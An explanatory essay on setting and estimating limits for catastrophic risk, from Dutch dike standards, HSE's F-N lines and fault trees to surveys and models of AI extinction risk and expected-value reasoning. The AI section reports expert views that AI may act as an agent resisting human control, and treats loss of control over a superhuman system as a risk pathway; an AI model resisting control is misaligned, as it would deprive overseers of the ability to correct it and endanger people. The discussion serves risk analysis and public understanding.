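In 1953 a storm surge killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. The mathematician David van Dantzig advised the committee that planned the new sea defences. His paper *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956) set out how to choose the height of a dike. A higher dike costs more to build but lets in fewer floods, so the best height is the one that minimises the sum of building costs and expected flood damage.

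In a simplified version of his model, each extra metre costs k, each flood causes damage V, and future losses are discounted at a yearly rate r. A dike raised by h metres floods with a yearly probability of p₀e^(−αh), where p₀ is the present probability and α shows how quickly higher water levels become rarer. The total cost is then:

total cost = kh + p₀e^(−αh) × V/r

It is lowest when one more centimetre of dike costs exactly as much as the flood damage it prevents. At that height, the yearly probability of a flood is:

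p = rk/(αV)

For a dike that costs €100 million per metre and protects property worth €10 billion, with r at 4% and α at 3, the best flood probability is about one in 7,500 a year. If the dike protected ten times as much property, the best probability would be one in 75,000. The expected loss would be about €1.3 million a year in both cases, because the best probability falls in proportion to the damage a flood would do.

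The formula has no upper limit on anyone's risk, so it would leave a few farms behind a low dike if a higher one cost more than the farms were worth. Since 2017, Dutch standards have therefore combined cost-benefit analysis with a limit on individual risk. Nobody behind a primary dike should have a yearly risk of drowning above one in 100,000. If a flood would kill 1% of the people in an area, for example, this limit allows one flood in 1,000 years. The standards are stricter where a flood could kill many people at once. They range from roughly one flood in a few hundred years to one in 100,000 years, depending on the stretch of dike, and the water authorities have until 2050 to meet them.

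### Where a limit can come from

Regulators who infer a limit from people's behaviour follow an approach that the engineer Chauncey Starr set out in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). Starr assumed that society had found a rough balance between risks and benefits by trial and error, so accident statistics would reveal which risks people accept. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefits of activities such as skiing, driving and flying. People seemed to accept voluntary risks, such as those of skiing, about 1,000 times as great as risks imposed on them. HSE also tolerates more risk for workers than for the public, though its upper limit for workers is only ten times as high.

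The weakness of this method is that people may live with a risk because they don't know about it or cannot avoid it. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues instead asked members of a civic organisation in Oregon and their spouses to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. The respondents thought many of the existing risks were too high, which casts doubt on Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic described how people's judgements of a hazard depend heavily on how much they dread it and how unfamiliar it is.

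Surveys, unlike accident statistics, can cover accidents that have never happened. But the Oregon respondents were a small, civic-minded group from one American state, and few people have a settled opinion about whether the right limit for a disaster is one in a million or one in a billion. Surveys show more reliably which hazards worry people most. HSE accepted that an identical risk from two hazards "does not mean the same thing to everyone".

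HSE and the NRC relied heavily on comparisons with everyday risks. These make small numbers easier to grasp and show whether a new hazard would noticeably change someone's chance of dying. But they leave out the hazard's benefits, which Kaplan and Garrick thought essential to judging its risk. Separate risks also add up, so someone exposed to 100 activities, each with a broadly acceptable risk of one in a million, could face a total risk of one in 10,000.

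Cost-benefit analysis considers what people gain from accepting a risk and what it would cost to reduce it, which comparisons between risks leave out. It can therefore justify different limits for the same hazard. HSE advises against most new housing where the yearly risk of death from a nearby chemical plant exceeds ten in a million. This threshold is a tenth of HSE's upper limit for the public, because refusing planning permission costs little compared with making an existing site safer. The analysis also requires someone to choose a monetary value for each life.

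HSE combined these approaches deliberately. Its upper limits give everyone a minimum of protection, and below those limits costs are weighed against benefits. HSE's second reason for the limits matters more for catastrophes. It believed that society regards some risks as unacceptable because "the consequences are too extreme, however small the likelihood". HSE set no figure for such risks, and a limit on individual risk cannot be used to identify them.

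### Limits on accidents that kill many people

Individual risk does not depend on how many people share it. Stanley and colleagues note that an event that kills one person and an event that kills more than 100 can carry the same individual risk. Regulators who want to limit large accidents therefore have to look at societal risk, the chance that a single event kills many people at once. They usually plot it as an F-N curve, an exceedance curve that shows the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. Both axes are normally logarithmic, with each step a tenfold increase.

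HSE has published one point on such a graph. It proposes to regard an industrial site as intolerable if accidents killing 50 or more people are likely to happen there more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from a decision about a group of installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable once the operators had made improvements. HSE therefore based its general limit on a political decision about one place.

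O'Donnell (2009) reports in *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment for Land Use* that HSE later found about 50 of some 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the limit. This did not lead to closures. HSE wrote in its guidance for chemical sites, since withdrawn, that its policy was "not to enforce risk reduction" for purely societal risks, and that it hoped operators would take affordable measures voluntarily.

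To judge accidents of other sizes, a regulator has to draw a line through the point. HSE drew one with a slope of −1, which means that accidents with ten times as many deaths may happen a tenth as often. Dutch policy on hazardous installations has used a guide value with a slope of −2, so that ten times as many deaths require a hundredth of the frequency. The Dutch line also starts lower, at one in 100,000 a year for ten or more deaths. Drawing both slopes through the British point shows what the slope alone does:

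Slope −1: F = 0.01/N

Slope −2: F = 0.5/N²

| Deaths in one accident | Expected deaths a year from this band, slope −1 | Expected deaths a year from this band, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 0.023 | 0.09 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.023 | 0.0009 |

With a slope of −1, every tenfold band of deaths contributes the same expected loss, because the fall in frequency exactly offsets the rise in deaths. Van Dantzig's formula has the same property. With a slope of −2, each band may contribute only a tenth as much as the one before it, so the line is much stricter on large accidents. The −2 line is more lenient below 50 deaths only because both lines here pass through the British point.

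Risk analysts call extra strictness about large accidents scale aversion. One argument for it is that a large accident can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a whole community, while the same number of deaths spread over many accidents does not. The argument against it is that a regulator who spends more to prevent a death in a large accident has less to spend on small ones, and may save fewer lives in total. O'Donnell reported that a literature review found little evidence that the public objects to large accidents just because of their size. People reacted more strongly to accidents that they dreaded, that seemed to warn of further danger, or for which they blamed a company or the government. On balance, opinion was against building scale aversion into the numbers. The evidence on public reactions concerns accidents that society survives, so it is a poor guide to how people would judge an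 event that nobody survives.

### Extending the line to eight billion deaths

Nothing in the mathematics stops either line at a few thousand deaths. Extended to the whole world population, they give these yearly limits:

Slope −1: 0.01/8,000,000,000 = 1.25 in a trillion

Slope −2: 0.5/8,000,000,000² ≈ 8 in 10²¹

This is arithmetic far outside the range for which HSE meant its criterion. HSE applies it directly only to major industrial installations and warns that it may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. The withdrawn guidance also hints at how far its writers expected the line to run. It converted the line into a limit on total expected deaths of 75,000, apparently per million years, or 0.075 a year. Adding up F for every number of deaths from one to 1,000 gives the same result:

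0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.075

The extended limits are still useful for comparison. Hazard B, the imaginary hazard with a one in eight billion chance each year of killing everyone, is 100 times as likely as the limit at slope −1 allows, yet each person's risk from it is 8,000 times smaller than the risk HSE calls broadly acceptable. A hazard with a one in a million chance each year of killing everyone would be at the edge of HSE's broadly acceptable band for individual risk, even though it would be 800,000 times as likely as the limit at slope −1 allows and would cause an expected average of 8,000 deaths a year.

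A regulator who looked only at individual risk could approve a hazard that far exceeds the F-N line. The choice of slope matters even more, since the two extended limits differ by a factor of 160 million. Neither slope comes from a decision about human extinction. Both limits cover only people alive today, so an analyst who wanted to include later generations would have to add them separately.

HSE applies its criterion to each site separately. If all 1,400 British sites were exactly at the limit, an accident with 50 or more deaths would happen about every three and a half years on average, though most people would still live near only one or two of the sites. If several activities could each kill everyone, however, everyone bears the risk from all of them, so a limit on each activity protects people only if somebody also limits the total.

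### The case against F-N limits

Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander objected to the whole method in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997). They argued that a limit line can lead to incoherent choices because it applies to each point of the curve separately, not to the total harm.

An invented example shows how this happens. Under the line with a slope of −1, accidents with ten or more deaths may happen once in 1,000 years and accidents with 1,000 or more deaths once in 100,000 years. Two models of the same plant disagree about its dangers:

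| | Yearly chance of 10 or more deaths | Yearly chance of 1,000 or more deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 0.001 | 0.00001 | |
| Model A: one possible accident, with 10 deaths | 0.0016 | 0 | Fails |
| Model B: one possible accident, with 1,000 deaths | 0.000016 | 0.000016 | Fails |
| Average of the two models | 0.000808 | 0.000008 | Passes |

A plant can be intolerable under each of two risk models, yet pass when a regulator considers the models equally likely to be right and averages their curves. Averaging doesn't make the plant safer, and the regulator would reject it on learning which model was correct. Models often disagree about accidents that have never happened, so this problem matters in practice.

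A plant can also fail against the line while a more dangerous one passes. Under model B, the plant fails with an expected loss of 0.016 deaths a year. Another plant whose curve ran exactly along the line from one death to 1,000 would pass, even though its expected loss would be 0.075 deaths a year, almost five times as much.

Evans and Verlander preferred to give each accident size a weight for its severity, multiply the weight by the frequency of accidents of that size, add up the results and compare the totals. A limit on the total avoids the first problem, because the average of two totals that are too high is also too high. The limit gives large accidents extra importance only if someone chooses weights that rise faster than the number of deaths.

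Defenders of F-N curves mostly answer that regulators do not use the lines mechanically. O'Donnell acknowledged the objection, pointed to a 1998 note by Hirst that had considered it, and still listed "no significant disadvantages" for F-N curves. Planners can use the lines he described for a first assessment, then look at which accidents contribute most to the total. HSE took a similar view, calling the method a helpful tool "if used sensibly" when little else is available. This defence works for a site that inspectors examine in detail before they decide. It is weaker where a company or regulator treats the line as the decision itself, which the word "intolerable" encourages.

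HSE later accepted part of this point. Its guidance for chemical sites made expected deaths the preferred measure, partly because research had cast doubt on scale aversion. Using expected deaths avoids the contradiction between the two models, but a regulator who relies on that measure alone would again treat hazards A and B as equally bad.

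## Can very small probabilities of catastrophe be estimated?

A limit of one in a million a year is useful only if somebody can tell whether a hazard exceeds it. The odds of hazard B were given, but those of a real machine failing catastrophically have to be estimated. Engineers cannot wait for enough disasters to measure how often they happen, so they calculate the probability from smaller, more frequent failures. This method has worked fairly well for machines whose parts are well understood. For unprecedented events, the chance that the calculation is wrong can be far larger than the probability it produces.

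### Fault trees and shared causes

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of a rare accident by combining the chances of the failures that lead to it. Analysts often draw a fault tree, which traces the accident back to its possible causes. If the accident requires several failures together, analysts multiply their probabilities, provided the failures are independent. They add the probabilities when any one failure is enough, which is accurate as long as the probabilities are small.

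Suppose that the peroxide at the chemical store has to stay cold. It explodes only if the main cooler stops, the backup cooler fails to start and the temperature alarm doesn't work. The main cooler stops if its compressor breaks (six chances in 100 a year) or its coolant leaks (four in 100). The backup and the alarm each fail one time in 100 when needed:

main cooler stops: 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.1 per year

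explosion: 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year

Records of ordinary coolers and alarms were enough to estimate the chance of an explosion at one in 100,000 a year, without anyone having to observe one.

Now suppose that both coolers and the alarm get their power from one electrical panel, which burns out once in 1,000 years on average. A single failure can then cause the explosion:

0.00001 + 0.001 = 0.00101 per year

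The risk is about 100 times higher, although every figure for the coolers and the alarm is unchanged. A third cooler on the same panel would hardly reduce it. Engineers call the failure of several parts from one shared cause a common-cause failure, and they can allow for it only if they think of it. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables and disabled emergency cooling systems that were supposed to back each other up.

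An event tree runs in the other direction, from an initial failure to its possible outcomes. A simple example is the calculation that connects the American limit on core damage with the risk to a reactor's neighbours.

### The accident record

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. The study's analysts, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, put the chance of a reactor's core melting at about one in 20,000 per year. In the executive summary, they estimated that accidents at 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, roughly as often as meteorites would.

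The NRC then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in 1978 that the method was sound and that the NRC should use it more. But it could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it thought the analysts had greatly understated their uncertainty, partly because the data were poor and because common causes of failure and human behaviour were hard to account for. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Two months later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

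Half a century of operation now allows a rough test of the figure for core melts:

| | Reactor-years, roughly | Core melts expected at 1 in 20,000 | Core melts observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 |
| World | 20,000 | 1 | 5 |

The five melts were at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima. The count leaves out prototypes and smaller accidents in which some fuel melted. The American result is compatible with the estimate, which implies about a one in five chance of at least one melt in that time. The world total fits less well, since five independent melts would be very unlikely if the estimate were right. But the three at Fukushima had the same cause, a tsunami, and the analysts had studied American designs, not Chernobyl's. The estimate was probably too low by a factor of a few rather than a thousand. The record is too short to test the claim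 about 1,000 deaths once in a million years.

NASA managers' figures for the Space Shuttle were much further from the truth. After Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the investigating commission, asked people at the agency how likely such a loss was. Engineers put it at around one in 100 flights, while managers put it as low as one in 100,000. Feynman remarked that at the managers' rate NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. By 2011 NASA had flown 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

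The managers had treated earlier flights with damaged seals as evidence that the damage was tolerable. The joint that failed had two rubber seals, the second as a backup for the first, but the cold on the morning of the launch stiffened both.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Every such estimate assumes that the analysts made no serious mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this assumption matters when the estimate is tiny. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument behind the estimate is sound. A report gives only the probability of X if A is true, written P(X|A). The probability that a decision maker needs is:

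P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose that a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Arguments that look this good turn out to be flawed one time in 1,000, and if this one is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. Then:

P(X) = 1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000 + 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/1,000,000

The result is 1,000 times the report's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility of error. If the analysts lowered their estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

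A flaw rate of one in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and his co-authors cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong in about 1–2% of cases, even though lives depend on the sums. The paper separates errors of calculation, model and theory:

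- In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.
- In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.
- Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory had no place for heat from radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered.

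Ord and colleagues argue that correcting for possible error raises an estimate as low as one in a billion. The true risk could be even smaller, but almost every other possible value is higher. For the same reason, their correction lowers extremely high estimates. It barely changes moderate ones, perhaps from 10% to 10.001%.

The method's weak point is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. If that chance is one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total in the example falls to about two in a billion. According to the paper, this number is the hardest to estimate, and in most cases people can only guess it. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that an estimate is overconfident than for correcting it.

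Analysts can reduce this problem by adding a second argument for safety that does not depend on the first. If each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But an error in a theory can undermine both arguments if they rely on it, just as a fault in one electrical panel can shut down two coolers.

Very small probabilities can be reliable. A ticket in a lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has one chance in 13,983,816 of winning the jackpot, and nobody doubts the figure because the mechanism is simple and the draws are frequent. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a contrasting case, in which a physicist at a conference on global catastrophes spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. At that level, the chance of a mistake in the physics matters far more than the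 figure.

### Why survival proves so little

Humanity's survival so far, which people sometimes cite as evidence that the risk of extinction is small, is hard to interpret because nobody could ever observe the opposite. Suppose that in a safe kind of universe nearly every planet survives for billions of years, while in a dangerous kind 999 planets in 1,000 are destroyed. A visitor who picked a planet at random and found it intact would have strong evidence of being in the safe kind. The planet's own inhabitants would not have the same evidence, because they would find their planet intact in either kind. This bias, which arises because only survivors can look at the record, is called an observation selection effect. Philosophers disagree about how far to discount survival as evidence, since observers are also more likely to exist at all in a safe universe.

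Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that the safety case for a particle collider had overlooked this effect. They also found a way to avoid it when estimating the rate of cosmic disasters. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster could reach them. The Earth formed late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded that such disasters strike a given planet less than about once in a billion years. This bound depends on a model of when planets formed, which could contain the kinds of error that Ord and his co-authors describe.

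Other natural risks leave evidence in places where a disaster would not have wiped out the observers. Astronomers can count craters on the Moon and track asteroids with telescopes. In a 2019 paper, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the age of *Homo sapiens*, about 200,000 years, to set bounds on the risk of extinction from all natural causes combined. If that risk were one in 14,000 each year, the chance of our species lasting this long would be below one in a million. If it were one in 87,000, the chance would be 10%. They tested several models of the selection effect and judged that it was unlikely to invalidate these bounds.

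This reasoning is of little use for estimating risks that people have created recently. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. Even without allowing for selection, humanity would have had a one in 20 chance of surviving those years if the yearly risk of a war that killed everyone had been 3.6%. There is no record for AI systems more capable than people.

### Asking people about AI

Without a record, most estimates of catastrophe from AI come from asking people. The best-known surveys are those of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The outcome in question was "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so the answers also cover futures in which people survive but lose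 control for good. Different groups of researchers saw different wordings:

| Cause and period in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Only 15% of the people invited took part in the survey. Some gave very high figures, which made the means much higher than the medians. The medians are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than the outcome from AI advances in general, yet its median was higher. The 2022 survey showed the same pattern. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders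 of magnitude depending on how researchers asked the question. Those who saw examples of low-probability events gave much lower answers.

The newest edition is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to a Czech news report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the question about extinction or disempowerment received 1,489 answers, with a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. About a tenth of the people contacted responded. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, so the answers don't reflect the nearly two years of AI progress in between.

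Forecasting panels try to ask more precise questions, and some include people with a good record of predicting world events, known as superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026. The institute asked about a catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median AI expert gave these probabilities:

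| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Anyone who wants a single figure must therefore also estimate how likely each scenario is. The institute had to correct an earlier report on this question. According to a comment on the forum post *Introducing LEAP*, the report had presented 23% as the probability of rapid progress by 2030, but the 23% was the experts' prediction of what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched events.

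### How far the estimates spread

Individual estimates differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Estimates also differ in their time limits and conditions. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with no time limit. It also reports 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

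An estimate depends on the harm it covers as much as on the period. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the collapse of civilisation does not imply extinction, because something would still have to kill the survivors. An estimate for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity therefore cannot be used as an estimate of extinction. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports another threshold from a panel of more than 270 experts, who saw a 10% chance of over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years unless safeguards improve.

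Some of the disagreement is real, however. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can switch off and one that saw it as an agent that may resist control. The least worried experts also knew the least about AI safety concepts. Ignorance may make people complacent, or people who already worry may be more likely to study the subject, and the survey does not show which.

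Who answers the question can affect the result more than its wording does. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people a version of the AI Impacts question before and after a Harvard talk on the danger of AI. Among the 89 people whose two answers they matched, the median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The audience had chosen to come, Soares was the speaker, and respondents had to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

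Estimates can also agree without being accurate. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes how 241 language models answered the AI Impacts question. The middle 90% of their estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human experts'. But developers train these models on much of the same text, including the published surveys, so their answers are far from independent.

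### Building a risk model for AI

Some researchers would rather calculate the risk step by step, as nuclear engineers do. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain that ordinary fault trees suit AI poorly because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, the way engineers divide a power grid into generators and breakers. An AI system may also fail in ways its assessors never listed. In the paper's method, assessors instead trace paths from a system's capabilities to harm in society. They place each likelihood and severity in a broad band, such as an order of magnitude, and write down the assumptions behind it.

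Jackson and colleagues compare two related approaches. A scenario-based model breaks one route to disaster into steps and assigns a probability to each. A Bayesian network also records how the steps depend on one another, and analysts can update it with evidence from new tests or incidents. Both approaches still require judgment. In an invented example, a cyberattack needs four steps, and experts estimate that each has a one in ten chance of succeeding if the earlier ones do. The estimated chance that the whole attack succeeds is then one in 10,000. If the true chance at every step is three times the estimate, the true chance of a successful attack is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times the estimate.

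Such models still have an advantage over a bare opinion, because critics can point to the step they dispute. This is useful for attacks in which people misuse AI, where some steps resemble past events. It is less useful for loss of control over a superhuman system, where experts disagree about whether the steps are possible.

### Do the numbers mean anything?

Many critics think that people should stop giving probabilities for such events. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable. A forecast of a 10% chance of extinction fails this test, because survival would be compatible with it and nobody would be left to confirm extinction. The blog post *The case against assigning probabilities to existential risk* adds that giving a number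 implies there is a way to estimate it, and that no such way exists for unprecedented events. It suggests that an honest range might run from 1% to 99%.

An essay in Breakthrough Journal argues that debate over the chance of doom distracts from how a disaster would happen. It calls on analysts to examine the pathways and assumptions behind each estimate, and argues that extinction is the wrong standard. It criticises a RAND study that ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there are too few warheads, although such a war might kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people.

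Better forecasting can answer part of this criticism. Forecasters can also predict smaller events, where their predictions can be checked against what happens. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about the chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage, and the median answer was 62%. A good record on such questions would justify some trust in a forecaster, but it would not show that the same person can judge the chance of extinction, which may come about in a quite different way.

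Giving up numbers has a cost as well. The same blog post recounts Toby Ord's defence that a phrase such as "grave risk" could mean anything from 1% to 99%. The stronger defence is that a decision often implies a number, whether or not anyone states it. Imagine a safeguard that costs €10 billion and would certainly prevent, until 2030, an AI catastrophe that kills 800 million people, a tenth of humanity. If a government values each life at €2 million, the deaths would cost €1,600 trillion. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of the catastrophe exceeds:

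€10 billion ÷ €1,600 trillion = 1/160,000

A government that weighs expected losses and refuses to pay for the safeguard is acting as if the chance of catastrophe were below the break-even point of one in 160,000, though it may have other reasons for refusing, such as a limited budget or doubts about the safeguard. The decision doesn't require a precise estimate, only a judgement about whether the chance is above or below that point. The median expert's lowest figure for a catastrophe by 2030 was 0.08%, or one in 1,250, which is more than 100 times the break-even point, so experts who disagree by a factor of ten could still agree to buy the safeguard.

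The conclusion is much less secure if the safeguard has only a one in 100 chance of working. The break-even point then rises to one in 1,600, just below that lowest figure, so a modest error in an estimate that nobody can check would reverse the decision.

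## Should a tiny chance of an enormous loss be weighed by its expected value?

The break-even calculation for the €10 billion safeguard assumes that a government should multiply the lives at stake by the chance of losing them. The general rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss. When outcomes can be good as well as bad, it is to choose the one with the highest expected value, calculated the same way. Some people defend the rule because it works well over many choices, and others because they think consistent preferences require it.

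### Averaging over many choices

Suppose a health service must choose between a treatment that saves one life for certain and another with a one-in-ten chance of saving 20. The second saves two lives on average, but if the service uses it only once, it will probably save nobody. Over 1,000 separate uses, it will almost certainly save between 1,400 and 2,600 people, while the first treatment would save 1,000. This follows from the law of large numbers, which states that the average result of many independent trials comes close to the expected value.

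This argument holds only if there are many trials with independent outcomes and the decision maker can carry on after a run of bad luck. The trials can involve different risks, so a government that weighs thousands of small risks by expected loss will probably lose fewer lives overall than one that doesn't. That is a good reason to use the rule for factory fires and air crashes.

The argument fails when a loss ends the series. A firm might repeatedly stake all its capital on ventures that each have a 90% chance of tripling it and a 10% chance of losing it all. Each venture multiplies the firm's capital by 2.7 on average. After 50 ventures, its expected capital is about 3.7 × 10²¹ times what it started with, but its chance of still existing is one in 194. The average is high only because the firm would be enormously rich in the rare case that it survived. Humanity is in the same position when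 it risks extinction, because it would have no later trials in which to make up the loss.

### The axioms of expected utility

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave an argument that applies to a single choice. They set out conditions, or axioms, for consistent preferences, which textbooks usually present as four:

- Completeness: a person can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: someone who thinks A better than B, and B better than C, also thinks A better than C.
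- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B still prefers A when both options carry the same added chance of some third outcome.

Anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if they gave each outcome a number, its utility, and picked the option with the highest expected utility. The conditions don't require a choice to be repeated, so the result also holds for a loss that can happen only once.

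But the axioms do not determine how much utility to assign each outcome. One official might make utility equal to the number of lives saved, and another might use its square root. If they must choose between saving 100 lives for certain and a one in ten chance of saving 2,000, the first official takes the gamble, which saves 200 on average. The second prefers the certain 100, because its utility is √100 = 10, while the gamble's expected utility is √2,000 ÷ 10, or about 4.5. Both obey the axioms, so anyone who thinks eight billion deaths are eight billion times as bad as one needs a separate argument, for example that the last victim's life matters as much as the first's.

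Someone who would not accept even a tiny chance of extinction in exchange for an ordinary benefit violates continuity, an axiom of expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four challenges to the theory: infinite or unbounded value, goods that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. Unbounded value and risk aversion matter most for tiny chances of enormous loss.

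### Do future generations count?

Hazard A, which kills one person every year, and hazard B, which has a one in eight billion chance each year of killing everyone, have the same expected loss if only people alive today count. The tie disappears once future generations are included. In a 2013 paper, Nick Bostrom estimated that the Earth could still support at least 10¹⁶ human lives. If extinction prevents all of them, hazard B costs an average of about 1.25 million lives a year:

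10¹⁶ ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1,250,000

Even if humanity would otherwise last only another 1,000 years, with ten billion births a century, the expected loss would be 13.5 lives a year from hazard B and about one from hazard A. On Bostrom's figure, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives.

The case for counting future lives is that a good life has value whenever someone lives it. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the war that kills everyone would destroy the rest of human history.

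Others hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. On this view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but preventing later births does not make it worse, because people who are never born miss nothing. The philosopher Jan Narveson defended a similar view, that we have a duty to make people happy but no duty to create more people who would be happy.

Each view has an awkward consequence. If every additional good life improves the world, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one that flourishes. If only harm to particular people counts, a government could bury waste that will injure people in 300 years without wronging anyone, because those people would not have existed otherwise. The decision to bury the waste would also change who meets whom, and therefore which children are born.

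Someone who rejects both views can still think hazard B is worse than hazard A, because people alive today care about what will happen to their families, languages and institutions. This reason is not enough to calculate how much worse B is.

### The St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugger

When the possible stakes have no upper limit, someone who follows expected value can end up caring about almost nothing except very unlikely outcomes. The oldest example is a game that Nicolaus Bernoulli described in 1713. In the modern version, a casino tosses a coin until it lands tails. It pays €2 if that happens on the first toss, €4 on the second, €8 on the third, and so on:

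expected value = 1/2 × €2 + 1/4 × €4 + 1/8 × €8 + … = €1 + €1 + €1 + …

The expected payout is infinite, so a player who goes by expected value should pay any price for a ticket. Yet half of all games pay €2, and only one in 512 pays more than €1,000. If the casino can pay no more than about €1 billion, the ticket is worth only €31, because the rest of its expected value comes from prizes the casino could not pay.

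According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Gabriel Cramér proposed in 1728 that wealth above some limit adds no value. He also saw that the paradox could be resolved if each further increase in wealth mattered less. If the value of money rises with its square root, for example, the ticket is worth about €5.83. But a casino can restore the paradox by paying €4, €16, €64 and so on, whose square roots match the original prizes of €2, €4 and €8. Karl Menger showed in 1934 that raising the prizes can restore the paradox for any utility without an upper limit.

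On an F-N line with a slope of −1, each tenfold range of death tolls, such as 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000, contributes the same expected number of deaths, so the total would be infinite if accidents could grow without limit. The economist Martin Weitzman derived a similar result for climate catastrophe. For deaths among people alive today, the world's population sets a limit.

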